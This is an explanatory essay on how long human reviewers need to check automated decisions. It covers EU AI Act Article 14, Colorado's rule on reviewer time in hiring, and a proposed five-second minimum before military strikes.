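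A good fallback leaves room to correct a mistake. An airport can hold the bag for a second search, and a passport gate can send the traveller to a staffed desk. The desk needs enough officers to handle these travellers. If 2,000 travellers an hour use the gates, 5% of them time out and each of those needs three minutes with an officer, the airport needs five officers at the desk. With fewer, the queue will grow and the officers will be as hurried as the reviewers.

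A safe fallback also takes some pressure off the reviewer, who can let the time run out instead of guessing. This works only where waiting does little harm. A missile crew has no safe fallback, because holding fire can be as deadly as firing.

### Europe's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit, policing and border control. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

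Awareness alone does little to help, as Skitka's study of students showed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review, although an overseer with two seconds could hardly interpret an output or decide to overrule it. Its firmest requirement is that two competent people separately confirm any match from a system that identifies people at a distance, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it. This does not apply where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate for police, border or asylum work. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

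As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's rule on the reviewer's time

Colorado has gone further by making the reviewer's time a matter of evidence. Its law on automated decisions covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Attorney General adopted detailed rules in November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main passages.

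Under Rule 6.2, if an employer looks at a system's ranking, score or recommendation of a person before or during a decision, the law presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the reviewer analysed substantial information other than the output, "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the expertise and authority to reach their own conclusion.

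In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it by showing evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list.

"Reasonably necessary" is vaguer than a number of seconds, but it suits the subject better because one work sample might take two minutes to read and another an hour. It also puts the burden on the employer, which controls the caseload. Staney, who writes about recruitment, can't remember anyone in 20 years asking recruiters to show how they reached a decision, although firms did track how fast they worked. An employer that gives one recruiter 400 applications a day will now have trouble claiming that the recruiter reviewed them independently.

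The rules also let employers point to a decision that went against the system's output, but this evidence is less convincing. A reviewer who usually agrees with the system and occasionally disagrees may or may not be checking properly. Accepting such evidence also invites the kind of gaming that Holstein and colleagues saw, since a firm could overrule its software now and then just to have an example to show.

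If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law's requirements don't apply to the system. Otherwise, a rejected candidate is entitled to an explanation and can ask for a human to review the decision. The employer must complete that review within 45 days, without help from AI. Although it helps only candidates who ask for it, this review may be the more useful protection, because it gives the second reviewer weeks instead of minutes and removes the recommendation that might sway them.

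The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier draft of the rules. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses needed at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appeared. The Attorney General's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber noted that this statement isn't binding. The dispute has limited practical effect for now. Staney reports that the adopted rules are not yet final, and that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

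### Five seconds before a lethal decision

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't specify how long that judgment should take. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants Congress to set a minimum. Its *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026) proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the resulting attack.

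The rule would apply to decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is no urgent threat. It would exclude defences against incoming rockets, shells and missiles, some of which must react in milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it. The minimum would be five seconds, but the armed forces could require longer where civilians were nearby or the target was unclear.

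ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of what is happening, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which ten-second delays in updating units' positions made it harder to tell friend from enemy. This is weak support because a late update leaves people with old information, whereas the display can keep updating during a pause before firing.

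Five seconds allows very little checking. A driver has to notice a lorry on the road ahead, but the naval officer in ARI's own example has to judge a system that is 94% confident a boat is hostile. She would need to know what could explain the other 6%, whether the radio signal came from the boat in the picture and whether the system had trained on boats like it. She could not find out any of this in five seconds. The boat is also closing on American ships, so a commander might well waive the rule.

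ARI accepts that five seconds might not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The UK Ministry of Defence reported that the crew had about a minute. If so, the case supports the proposal even less, because the crew had many times the minimum and still fired. They lacked independent evidence, and a pause alone would not have given them any.

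A five-second minimum review time could still help by ruling out instant approval and leaving a moment to cancel an attack if someone shouted a warning. But a legal minimum can become the normal amount. An officer who approved a target every five seconds could authorise 720 attacks an hour and still comply. The 20-second checks reported from Gaza would also comply.
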